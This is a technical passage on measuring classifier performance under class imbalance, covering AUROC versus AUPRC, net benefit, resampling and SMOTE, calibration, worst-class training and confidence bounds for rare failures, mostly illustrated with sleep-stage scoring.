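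Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but the correction makes it depend on prevalence. Burduk (2020), in *Classification Performance Metric for Imbalance Data Based on Recall and Selectivity Normalized*, gives the example of a classifier with a recall of 0.7 on each of two classes. Its kappa is 0.30 when the larger class has four times as many cases as the smaller one, 0.18 at ten times and 0.03 at a hundred times, even though recall on both classes stays the same. A low kappa on very rare failures can therefore mean a poor classifier or just a low prevalence, and kappas from different data sets are hard to compare.

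In the same example, the F1 score depends greatly on which class is treated as positive. At a hundred to one, it is 0.82 when the common class is positive and 0.04 when the rare class is.

DeepSleepNet scores higher than the 2015 networks on the first four measures in the table, ties with them on the geometric mean, and scores clearly lower on worst-class recall. It labels fewer segments N1, so it finds fewer of the true N1 segments but is right more often when it uses that label. The N1 F1 scores of 47.0% and 46.6% are too close to show this difference. Some of DeepSleepNet's lead in accuracy, kappa and macro-F1 may also come from the test data, because Supratak and colleagues kept up to 30 minutes of wakefulness before and after sleep, which gave them 7,927 wake segments instead of 3,380.

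### Areas under curves

The measures so far need a final label for each case. Many classifiers give each case a score, such as a probability of failure, and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often compare such classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, by calculating recall, precision and the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 at any prevalence, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it, AUPRC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.001 if 1 case in 1,000 is a failure.

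Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but doctors who relied on the new probabilities would advise even the patients at highest risk against more extensive surgery.

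The common advice is to prefer AUPRC to AUROC when classes are imbalanced, and Rongo and colleagues recommend this for sleep scoring. The usual reason, explained in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that the false positive rate divides the false alarms by a very large number of negatives, so it can look tiny even when there are many false alarms. *VAE-Inf* (2026) adds that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUROC.

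### The argument against preferring AUPRC

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is wrong as a general rule. They first write both areas in the same form. Take each positive case in turn and set the threshold t at its score. Let F(t) be the share of negatives above the threshold and q(t) the share of all cases above it. Then, averaging over the positive cases,

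AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of F(t) / q(t)

The prevalence p is the same for every classifier tested on a given data set, so the difference between the two areas when comparing classifiers comes from the division by q(t). Near the top of the ranking, few cases lie above the threshold, so q(t) is small and each false positive counts heavily, while a false positive further down has little effect.

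In a small example, ten records are ranked by score, and the failures are in second and sixth place. A developer can fix one mistake, either by swapping the first two records or by swapping the fifth and sixth. The table uses average precision, a common approximation of AUPRC that averages the precision at the rank of each failure.

| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.42 |
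| First and second swapped | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fifth and sixth swapped | 0.75 | 0.45 |

AUROC rises by the same amount for either swap, but average precision rises about eight times as much for the swap at the top. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of neighbouring records in the wrong order, while AUPRC gives more weight to pairs with higher scores.

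The choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter in use. If chemists can test only the most promising molecules, the top of the ranking matters most, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC. If missing a case is the worse error, as in early cancer screening, people will set a low threshold, and the mistakes that matter are the positives with low scores. They recommend AUROC here, however rare the disease is, and also when nobody yet knows how people will use the classifier.

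McDermott and colleagues' other objection is that choosing models by AUPRC can favor groups of users among whom failures are much more common. Failures in a higher-prevalence group tend to have higher scores, so correcting mistakes in that group raises AUPRC more. They prove a version of this for the case where the scores in the lower-prevalence group are accurate probabilities and its prevalence approaches zero. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the change with the best AUPRC mostly helped the higher-prevalence group, and in the more realistic set-up it made the ranking in the other group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups.

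The evidence from real data is weaker. It comes from classifiers trained on four public data sets, with groups compared by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias towards the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905, based on only eight comparisons).

They also used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers, and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. This explains how the advice spread, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

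There is still a good case against AUROC for very rare classes, even though the proofs establish what each area gives weight to. Brabec and Machlica describe intrusion detection, where fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases may be attacks and false alarms are expensive. An operator would never use a threshold with a false positive rate above 1 in 10,000, so 99.99% of the area under the ROC curve concerns thresholds nobody would choose. They draw two curves in which the classifier with the larger total area performs worse in the range an operator would use.

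McDermott and colleagues would probably agree about this example, since they also recommend AUPRC where false alarms are far worse than misses. Both papers suggest that rarity alone is a poor reason to choose either measure. But the choice does change results. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks, found that AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the methods quite differently on imbalanced test sets.

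Severe failures are hard to measure well with either area, because misses are very harmful and false alarms are very numerous. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for a related reason. The method's users want to find as many positives as possible while keeping the proportion of false flags below a limit, and neither area measures that. A monitoring team could similarly set the number of flags to what it can review, say 1,000 per 100,000 records, and report the share of all failures found among them.

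### Measures that include costs

Van Calster and colleagues think even a fixed limit is the wrong place to start, because a limit that sounds reasonable can imply very different trade-offs between misses and false alarms at different prevalences. They recommend deciding first how many false alarms one true positive is worth, and then calculating the net benefit:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

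Here n is the number of cases and t is the lowest probability at which a person should be willing to act. One example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. At that threshold the model flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. Operating extensively on everyone would have a net benefit of 0.428.

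The difference looks much larger when measured by accuracy, which is 79% for the model and 49% for operating on everyone. Accuracy treats an unnecessary operation as equal in harm to a missed cancer, which contradicts the 10% threshold. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities, which had been too low, more of the cancers exceeded the threshold, but nearly all of the summary measures based on final labels, including accuracy and F1, became markedly worse. A team that chose between the two versions by F1 would have kept the one with the less accurate probabilities.

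At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the monitor with a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.08 raises about 133 false alarms for each failure it catches. Using it is better than ignoring every record only if the benefit of catching one failure outweighs the harm of those false alarms.

### Raising the worst score with a weight

Worst-class recall shows a neglected class more clearly than any of the averages. But if it is used as a target, it is easy to raise without improving the classifier.

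Tsinalis and colleagues suggested stage weights for users who care more about one stage, but the same weights can be used just to get a better score, without changing the networks. Suppose the weight for N1 is 2, so that its probability counts double. Every segment already labelled N1 keeps its label, and any other segment switches to N1 if its N1 probability was more than half of its highest stage probability. N1 recall therefore cannot fall, and recall for the other stages cannot rise.

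The confusion matrix doesn't record the probabilities, so the exact loss of precision and accuracy is unknown, but the counts show why it occurs. The networks gave 32,751 segments a label other than N1, and only 1,108 of these, or 3.4%, were N1. To raise N1 recall from 60% to 80%, the weight has to switch 556 of those 1,108 to N1. If one in four of all the switched segments were N1, precision would fall from 38.7% to 34%, and overall accuracy could fall to 76%. If only one in ten were, precision would be 22% and accuracy could be as low as 67%. With a large enough weight, every segment is labelled N1, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 7.5%.

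Worst-class recall limits how far weighting N1 can raise the score, because it includes the other stages. Once N1 recall passes that of another stage, that stage becomes the worst, and a larger weight on N1 lowers the score. N2 recall starts at 77.9% and can only go down, so weighting N1 can never raise worst-class recall above that. N1 recall reported on its own doesn't have this limit.

With two classes and a very rare failure, the limit helps less. If a lower threshold raises the detector's recall from 0.90 to 0.95 and its false positive rate from 0.01 to 0.05, the recall of the safe class falls from 0.99 to 0.95, so worst-class recall rises from 0.90 to 0.95. But at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, precision falls from 8.3% to 1.9%, and a reviewer finds 53 false alarms for each failure instead of 11.

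Comparing precision at a similar prevalence helps to distinguish a classifier that separates the classes better from one that only gives the rare class more weight. In the comparison by Tsinalis and colleagues, the best N1 recall among earlier studies that also tested on independent data was 36%, with a rescaled precision of 88%. The 2015 networks had a recall of 60% at the same rescaled precision. Their precision should have dropped if they had merely labelled more segments N1, so the result suggests that they separated N1 from the other stages better, though it doesn't show what caused the gain.

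Recall and precision can also rise together. Supratak and colleagues first trained part of DeepSleepNet on a set in which they had duplicated segments of the rarer sleep stages until all five stages were equally common. On recordings of 62 healthy people, this part labelled 6,321 segments N1 when only 4,724 were, with a recall of 54.7% and a precision of 40.8%. They then added a component that uses the order of the segments and trained the whole network on recordings with the stages in their natural proportions. Recall rose to 59.3% and precision to 60.4%. They attribute the excess N1 labels to the duplicated segments, but they added the component and changed the training data at the same time, so the separate effects are unclear.

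### What to print beside a worst-class score

A report of a worst-class score should also give the measure, the class, the number of cases, and the precision at the prevalence expected in use. The measure matters because the worst score of the 2015 networks is 60% for recall and 39% for precision. The report should name the class because the worst class can change with the measure, the population or a weight. The number of cases shows how much evidence there is, and the report should include how many independent people or systems they came from. It should also state the prevalence used to calculate precision.

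The 2015 networks had an N1 recall of 59.9% (1,654 of 2,762 segments, from 20 people) and an N1 precision of 38.7% where N1 made up 7.5% of segments. If the classifier is meant for several settings, its precision should be reported for each.

Printing the whole confusion matrix is better still. Tsinalis and colleagues limited their comparison to earlier studies that had published one, because they could not rescale the results of the others.

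## Training on balanced samples and combining models

Weighting a finished classifier's outputs moves cases from one label to another, so any recall gained on one class comes with errors on the others. Many researchers change the training instead, hoping the model will learn to separate the rare class better. This sometimes works, but in much of the evidence, balancing the training data has mostly the same effect as weighting the outputs, and it also distorts the model's probabilities.

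### Why ordinary training neglects a rare class

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model is confidently wrong. The usual loss for one case is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. Grouped by class, this is

average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K

where K is the number of classes, p_k is the share of training cases in class k, and L_k is the average loss within that class. In the 2015 sleep recordings, N2's share is 0.475 and N1's is 0.075. A change to the model that lowers the N2 loss by 0.1 and raises the N1 loss by 0.6 still lowers the average slightly, so training favours it.

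Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué give a formula for the case where both classes follow bell curves of the same width. If the centres are two standard deviations apart and training data are plentiful, the most accurate rule makes these errors:

| Common cases per rare case | Rare cases missed | Common cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 56.0% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.05% |
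| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.0004% |

The curves overlap by the same amount in every row. A case at the centre of the rare class is about 7.4 times as likely under that class's curve as under the other, but when common cases are 1,000 times as frequent, its probability of being rare is only 0.7%. The model's probabilities in the last row are correct, but a rule that picks the more probable class will almost never pick the rare one.

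Real classifiers also differ in how much imbalance it takes to make them worse. When Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué varied the class ratio from 1:1 to 1:400 on genomic data, parametric models such as logistic regression got worse on the rare class at a milder imbalance than tree ensembles did.

### Five ways to balance

The table shows what each method would do with the 37,022 segments from 2015, of which 2,762 are N1 and 17,578 are N2.

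| Method | Procedure | Effect on the sleep data |
|---|---|---|
| Discard common cases (undersampling) | Keep as many cases of each class as the rarest class has | 13,810 segments remain |
| Repeat rare cases (oversampling) | Copy cases until every class is as large as the largest | Each N1 segment appears 6.4 times on average |
| Create synthetic rare cases | Generate new cases that resemble the real ones | 14,816 artificial N1 segments |
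| Weight the loss | Multiply each case's loss by a factor inversely proportional to its class's size | An N1 error counts 6.4 times as much as an N2 error |
| Balance the batches | Draw equal numbers from each class at every training step | A fifth of each batch is N1 |

Repetition, weights and balanced batches all have the same target. Each replaces the shares p_k with equal ones, so that training minimises

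balanced loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K) / K

This is the counterpart of balanced accuracy. Discarding cases from the common classes has the same target, but it estimates those classes' losses from far fewer cases. The methods can still give different models. For example, a network trained on the same N1 segment six times in every pass through the data may memorise it, and a single case with a very large weight can make training unstable.

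Synthetic cases change more than the shares. The standard method is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which Chawla and colleagues published in 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite it. SMOTE takes a rare case x_i, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x_j within the rare class at random, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

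x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

This assumes that any point between two rare cases also belongs to the rare class. If the class contains two unrelated kinds of failure, a point between them may look like a safe record.

Interpolation also works poorly on raw brain waves, because the waves in two segments don't line up and would partly cancel out. In *SleepEGAN*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes artificial signals and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This increased the number of N1 segments in a sleep data set from 2,804 to 8,120. They also gave N1 a weight of 1.5 in the loss.

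Researchers who use any method that copies or synthesises cases have to set the test data aside first. Otherwise copies or blends of test cases end up in the training set, and the test scores are too high. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole data set before splitting it. They also cite Vandewiele and colleagues (2021), who found more than 20 studies of preterm birth with near-perfect scores that fell sharply when the data were split before resampling.

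### What an ensemble adds to discarding

Discarding segments to balance the classes wastes data. One balanced sample from the 2015 recordings uses 2,762 of the 17,578 N2 segments, or 16%. If 20 networks each draw a sample independently, the share of N2 segments that none of them uses is (1 − 0.157)²⁰, or about 3%. This calculation pools all the recordings. Tsinalis and colleagues balanced the classes within each recording, so the unused share was probably somewhat higher, because recordings with little N1 contributed few N2 segments to any sample.

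EasyEnsemble and balanced random forests are general forms of this idea. EasyEnsemble draws several samples of common cases, each as large as the set of rare cases, and trains a boosted classifier on each sample together with all the rare cases. (Boosting adds simple classifiers one at a time, with more weight on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong.) It then combines the classifiers' outputs. A balanced random forest grows each decision tree on a new sample with equal numbers from each class, drawn with replacement.

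Averaging also makes the outputs less dependent on which common cases a sample happened to include. If M models have outputs with variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / M

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. In the 2015 study, every balanced sample contained the same N1 segments, so any peculiarity of those segments affected all 20 networks. The ensemble recovered most of the discarded N2 data but added no information about N1. This may be one reason why the single 2016 network, trained on balanced batches, recognised almost exactly as many N1 segments as the ensemble.

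For severe failures, balanced samples cover much less of the safe data. With 100 failures among 100,000 records, each balanced sample includes 0.1% of the safe records, and 20 samples together cover about 2%. A developer would need about 3,500 models to leave only 3% unused. With weights or balanced batches, a single model trains on all the safe records, but each failure then counts about 1,000 times as much as a safe record, and the model still has only 100 failures to learn from.

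Cheng and colleagues built an ensemble from ten versions of one network, saved at different points in a single training run, and combined their predictions by voting. This adds almost no training compute, but versions from the same run are likely to make similar errors, so ρ is probably high.

### What balancing does to probabilities

A model trained on a half-and-half sample learns that half of all cases are failures. If it has learned its training data well, its probabilities are right for a world in which that is true. Bayes' theorem shows how to correct them. In odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure, it says

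odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a record like this occurs among failures than among safe records. Balancing changes the odds before seeing the record but leaves the ratio alone, so the correction is

corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds / training odds)

Suppose the model outputs 0.99 for a record, and the real prevalence is 1 in 1,000. An output of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1. The training odds are 1 and the real odds are 1/999, so the corrected odds are 99 × 1/999, or 0.099, which is a probability of 9%.

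| Output after half-and-half training | Corrected probability at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

With several classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its real share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a sleep network trained on balanced classes gives a segment a 50% chance of being N1, 40% of being N2 and 10% of being wake. With the stage shares of the 2015 recordings, the corrected probabilities are 16%, 80% and 4%. The most probable stage changes from N1 to N2, so picking the most probable stage after the correction largely undoes the balancing.

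Whether to undo the effect of balancing depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. If a missed failure is k times as bad, a monitor should flag a record when its real probability of failure exceeds 1/(k + 1). Suppose one record in 1,000 is a failure and the monitor is trained on equal numbers of failures and safe records. Its score of 0.5 then corresponds to a real probability of 0.1%, which is the right threshold if k is 999. That value comes from the ratio of safe records to failures, not from a judgment about harm. If k were 50, the right threshold would be a real probability of about 2%, or about 0.95 on the balanced model's scale.

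### Evidence on calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 20%, about 20% turn out to be positive. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured this for two kinds of tree ensemble on five public data sets. Liu sorted the predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between predicted and actual frequency, giving larger bins more weight. These are the means over all data sets and models:

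| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Repeating rare cases | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Discarding common cases | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Discarding has the highest F1 score but by far the worst calibration, so a team that looked only at F1 would choose it. The other methods do little damage to calibration here, but four of the five data sets have fewer than four common cases for each rare one, so there was little imbalance to correct.

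In the fifth data set, which had 70 common cases per rare one, discarding common cases raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the error mainly to the small training set that remained, about 50 cases, because a control trained on a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But half of the control's cases were also rare ones, so its odds were distorted in the same way. A model that gave every case a 50% chance of being rare would have an error of about 0.49. A control with 50 cases in their natural proportions would have shown how much of the error came from the small sample.

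The low calibration error of 0.008 without balancing is also weak evidence that the model is useful. A model that gives every case a probability equal to the prevalence is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish between any two cases.

Recalibration in the table means Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's outputs to the observed frequencies on held-out data. Unlike the odds formula, it doesn't require the model to be calibrated for its training sample. But Liu had to reserve 30% of the training data for it, which is a serious loss when there are only a few dozen rare cases.

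Liu also applied the odds formula to gradient boosting after SMOTE, but the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. The formula may have failed because SMOTE changes which cases occur within the rare class, and so changes the likelihood ratio as well as the odds. Theoretical work reviewed by Intharah and colleagues supports this explanation by showing that SMOTE's points don't generally follow the rare class's distribution. But gradient boosting had an error of 0.082 without any resampling, which no correction for class shares can fix, so the test doesn't show how much of the failure is due to SMOTE.

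Larger studies find that balancing makes clinical models overestimate risk. Intharah and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2024), who developed 1,566 prediction models on four health databases. Randomly repeating or discarding cases generally didn't improve AUROC, and the models' risk estimates were too high. Andersen and colleagues (2026) found that balancing consistently worsened calibration and didn't systematically improve discrimination on ten clinical data sets with more than 600,000 patients. According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Carriero and colleagues found in simulations that recalibration could not fully correct the overestimates. Liu's good results with Platt scaling may therefore not hold everywhere.

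### Moving the threshold instead

If balancing mainly moves the point at which a model flags a case, a developer could train on the data as they are and lower the threshold. Intharah and colleagues compared these options in their own benchmark. They paired each data set with several types of classifier and counted how often SMOTE did better than no resampling:

| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
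|---|---|
| Geometric mean of recalls | 83.5% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| AUPRC | 34.3% |

Only the geometric mean depends on the threshold, so the pattern is what we would expect if SMOTE moved cases across the threshold without ranking them better. With random forests and gradient boosting, a threshold tuned on the training data beat SMOTE even on the geometric mean, by a median of about 0.04. Class weights did about as well as SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues also tried SMOTE with a recent model pre-trained on many artificial tables, and SMOTE lowered the median AUROC by 0.017 and the median AUPRC by 0.032.

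By contrast, in papers that introduce new versions of SMOTE, the new method beats the original in 79% of the comparisons that have a clear winner. Those papers rarely compare the new method with simpler alternatives. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies and found that only one compared its method with class weights and none measured calibration.

Some evidence favors resampling. Intharah and colleagues mention a benchmark by Kovács (2019) in which SMOTE raised the mean AUROC of all four classifiers tested, and another by R. Liu and Luo (2026) in which resampling was more competitive with several classes than with two. Intharah and colleagues restrict their own conclusion to tabular data.

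Neural networks learn their own features, and moving the threshold can't recover a distinction the network never learned. A network trained on too little N1 could in principle learn features that are useless for identifying it. But the evidence from image recognition mostly favours learning features from the natural mix of classes. Kang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the data as they were and then retrained only its final layer on balanced samples, which worked better than balancing from the start. Cao and colleagues (2019) similarly got better results by applying class weights only late in training. In the SleepEffFormer experiment, a weighted loss improved the F1 score for N1, but it was compared only with an unweighted loss, so the result doesn't show whether weighting works better than moving the threshold for sleep data.

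### Fitting the sampling to the measure

In *A deep learning architecture for temporal sleep stage classification*, Chambon, Galtier and colleagues (2017) recommend balanced sampling to raise balanced accuracy and ordinary random sampling to raise overall accuracy. They wanted to detect every stage well, however common it was, so they used batches of 128 segments with about a fifth from each stage. They write that random batches could suit someone who doesn't mind errors on N1, but that telling N1 from wake or REM requires balanced batches or batches with an even larger share of N1. The two forms of the loss above explain why this works. They say they observed the effect, but they used balanced sampling for all the methods they compared, so the paper has no figures for how large it was.

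DeepSleepNet is trained first on balanced samples and then on the natural mix of sleep stages. Its precision for stage N1 was 40.8% after the balanced training and 60.4% at the end. For the second part, Supratak and colleagues added a sequence component and used a learning rate 100 times lower for the layers they had already trained, because with equal rates the network began to favour the common stages. The natural mix and the sequence component could each have raised the precision, but the published counts help separate their effects.

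| | Balanced stage only | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| N2 segments labelled N3 | 2,435 | 1,158 |
| N3 segments labelled N2 | 472 | 1,552 |
| N2 segments labelled N1 | 1,846 | 906 |
| N1 segments labelled N2 | 747 | 827 |
| REM segments labelled N1 | 1,181 | 356 |
| N1 segments labelled REM | 916 | 639 |
| Overall accuracy | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.3% | 81.4% |

Between N2 and N3, total errors fell by only 7%, but most changed direction. The balanced network more often mislabelled N2 as the rarer N3, while the full network more often mislabelled N3 as the common N2. A shift in class shares would cause this change, which lowered recall for N3 from 93.5% to 79.4%. Between N1 and REM, errors fell in both directions and the total more than halved. A shift in shares would reduce one error and increase the other, so the network must have got better at telling the two stages apart.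 The sequence component is the likely reason, because human scorers also use neighbouring segments to separate N1 from REM. Between N1 and N2, both effects seem to be present, because total errors fell by a third but slightly more N1 segments were labelled N2.

### Training for the worst class

Balanced training still minimises an average error, so good results on four stages can offset bad results on the fifth, as they did for N1 in the 2015 networks. A developer who cares about the worst class can instead train the model to minimise the error on that class.

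Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos (2021), in *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*, do this for decision trees. Their objective is to choose the tree that maximises the smallest recall:

maximise min(R₁, R₂, …, R_K)

An equivalent problem is to maximise a number t on the condition that every class's recall is at least t. Mixed-integer optimisation software then selects which feature to test at each branch and which class to assign at each leaf. This software searches over yes-or-no choices and can prove that a solution is the best one. The same approach can maximise accuracy while keeping recall or precision above a chosen minimum. A safety team might prefer this version because the team can specify the recall it needs. But proving that a tree is optimal is slow. Aghaei and colleagues tested their software on trees with at most five levels and data sets of 47 to 3,196 cases, and it still didn't always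 finish within an hour.

For neural networks, the usual counterpart is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, L_G)

In group DRO, a group can be a class or part of one, such as N1 segments from people with sleep apnoea. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Unlike class weights, which depend only on how many cases a class has, group DRO would therefore also help a class that is common but hard to classify.

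A worst-class objective can also put too much weight on a group that can't improve. Part of the loss on sleep stage N1, for example, comes from disagreement between human scorers, and no model can remove that part. The objective would keep adding weight to N1 anyway, at the expense of the other stages. The opposite problem occurs with a network large enough to memorise its training data. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect, even if the network does badly on new cases from one of them.

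Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared specialised methods with discarding or reweighting data until the classes or groups were balanced. They found that balancing matched the best results, took less time to train and had no extra settings to tune. They also point out that the standard data sets for this research are very imbalanced, so the comparison may favour balancing. A data set in which the worst group is common but difficult would be a harder test.

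*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data from the larger group can reduce worst-group error in support vector machines, which place their boundary according to the most extreme training cases. When extreme values are fairly frequent, a larger group has more of them simply by being larger, and they push the boundary towards the smaller group. With groups of equal size, the push is about the same from each side.

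Protecting the worst class can greatly increase errors in the others. In the bell-curve example, the rule that maximises the smaller recall misclassifies 15.9% of each class, whatever the prevalence. Balanced sampling produces the same rule in this symmetrical case. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, this rule finds 84 of the 100 failures in 100,000 records but wrongly flags about 15,850 safe ones, while the most accurate rule finds about one failure and flags almost nothing else. Switching from the most accurate rule to the balanced one raises worst-class recall from under 1% to 84% but lowers overall accuracy from 99.9% to 84%. Only better features or more informative data would move the two curves further apart.

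Idrissi and colleagues also found that knowing which group each case belongs to matters more for choosing between trained models than for training them. This implies that developers should check the rare class separately when choosing which version of a model to keep. Cheng and colleagues trained with artificial N1 segments and extra weight on N1, but they chose their ten saved networks by overall accuracy, and only about 6% of the segments in that measure were N1.

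## Choosing categories and counting enough cases

Testers have to decide what the classes are before they can report the worst one. The sleep stages come from a scoring manual, but there is no agreed list of the ways an AI system can fail. A tester could treat help with fraud as one type of failure or as twenty, and the worst score depends on that choice.

Suppose a monitor has to recognise 20 equally common kinds of scam. It catches 50% of fake invoices and 95% of every other kind. Its recall for scams as a whole is 92.75%, so the weakness is barely visible if all scams are reported as one category. With a separate category for each kind, a test set of 1,000 scams would contain 50 fake invoices, and the monitor would miss about half of them. A test set of 100 scams would contain only five of each kind. By chance, about four of the 19 well-recognised kinds would then score 80% or less, and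 there is a 19% chance that fake invoices would score 80% or more.

Categories multiply quickly when testers combine attributes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a European fairness audit with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which combine into 2,592 groups. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a group's recall is 80% rather than 90%, a tester needs about 70 cases from that group, or about 180,000 cases across all the groups.

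Real data sets are much smaller and less even. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients. Analysts often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", so any poor performance on them goes unreported.

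Kearns and colleagues (2018) proposed multiplying each group's gap in performance by the group's share of the population, and requiring the result to stay below a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that is 1% of the population, the weighted gap is 0.007, which is below a limit of 0.01.

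### How much a small count can establish

A confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with a count. For k successes in n independent cases, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, has limits that satisfy

P(k or more successes, if the true rate is the lower limit) = 0.025

P(k or fewer successes, if the true rate is the upper limit) = 0.025

An exact 95% confidence interval uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, so it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, even for small counts.

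| Cases recognised | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28–99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87–92% |
| 4,500 of 5,000 | 90% | 89–91% |

For severe failures, testers often hope to see none at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

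The 3 in 3/n comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can exclude rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, because the interval leaves 2.5% on each side.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to 6.3/n, so the tester would need about 474,000 or 630,000 trials in total. A system's true failure rate also has to be much lower than the bound for it to pass reliably. A system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000,000 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. Measuring much rarer failures requires other estimators.

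The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that every failure is detected. If the test relies on a monitor with 60% recall, detecting no failures gives a bound of 5/n, and the required number of trials rises from 300,000 to 500,000.

### The lowest of several scores

The lowest score among several classes tends to underestimate the true recall of the worst class. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 90% on each of ten classes, and a tester has 50 cases of each. Each class's score is an unbiased estimate of its recall, but the lowest of the ten will be about 83% on average, because taking the minimum favors scores that chance has lowered.

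The bias grows as the categories get finer. In the next table, the tester has 5,000 cases and the true recall is 90% in every category.

| Categories | Cases in each | Expected lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 10 | 500 | 88% |
| 100 | 50 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 32% |

Comparing worst-class scores from tests with different numbers of categories or cases can therefore unfairly penalize the more thorough test. Himmelreich and colleagues cite a related finding by Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), who showed that common fairness measures exaggerate differences between groups and can indicate differences where there are none.

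An ordinary confidence interval doesn't solve this. In the example with ten classes of 50 cases, there is a 22% chance that at least one class scores 80% or lower. The exact interval for 40 of 50 runs from 66% to just under 90%. A tester who computed an interval only for the worst class would often conclude that the class was weaker than it is.

Simultaneous intervals account for the number of classes. The simplest kind, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among them. With ten classes, each interval has a confidence level of 99.5%, so the chance that any of them misses its true value is at most 5%, even if the classes' errors are related. Each interval also becomes about 40% wider. For a class with 40 of 50 cases correctly identified, the upper limit rises to 93%, so a true recall of 90% is no longer excluded. Cherian and Candès (2023) developed a less conservative method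 that uses resampling to give bounds for many groups at once.

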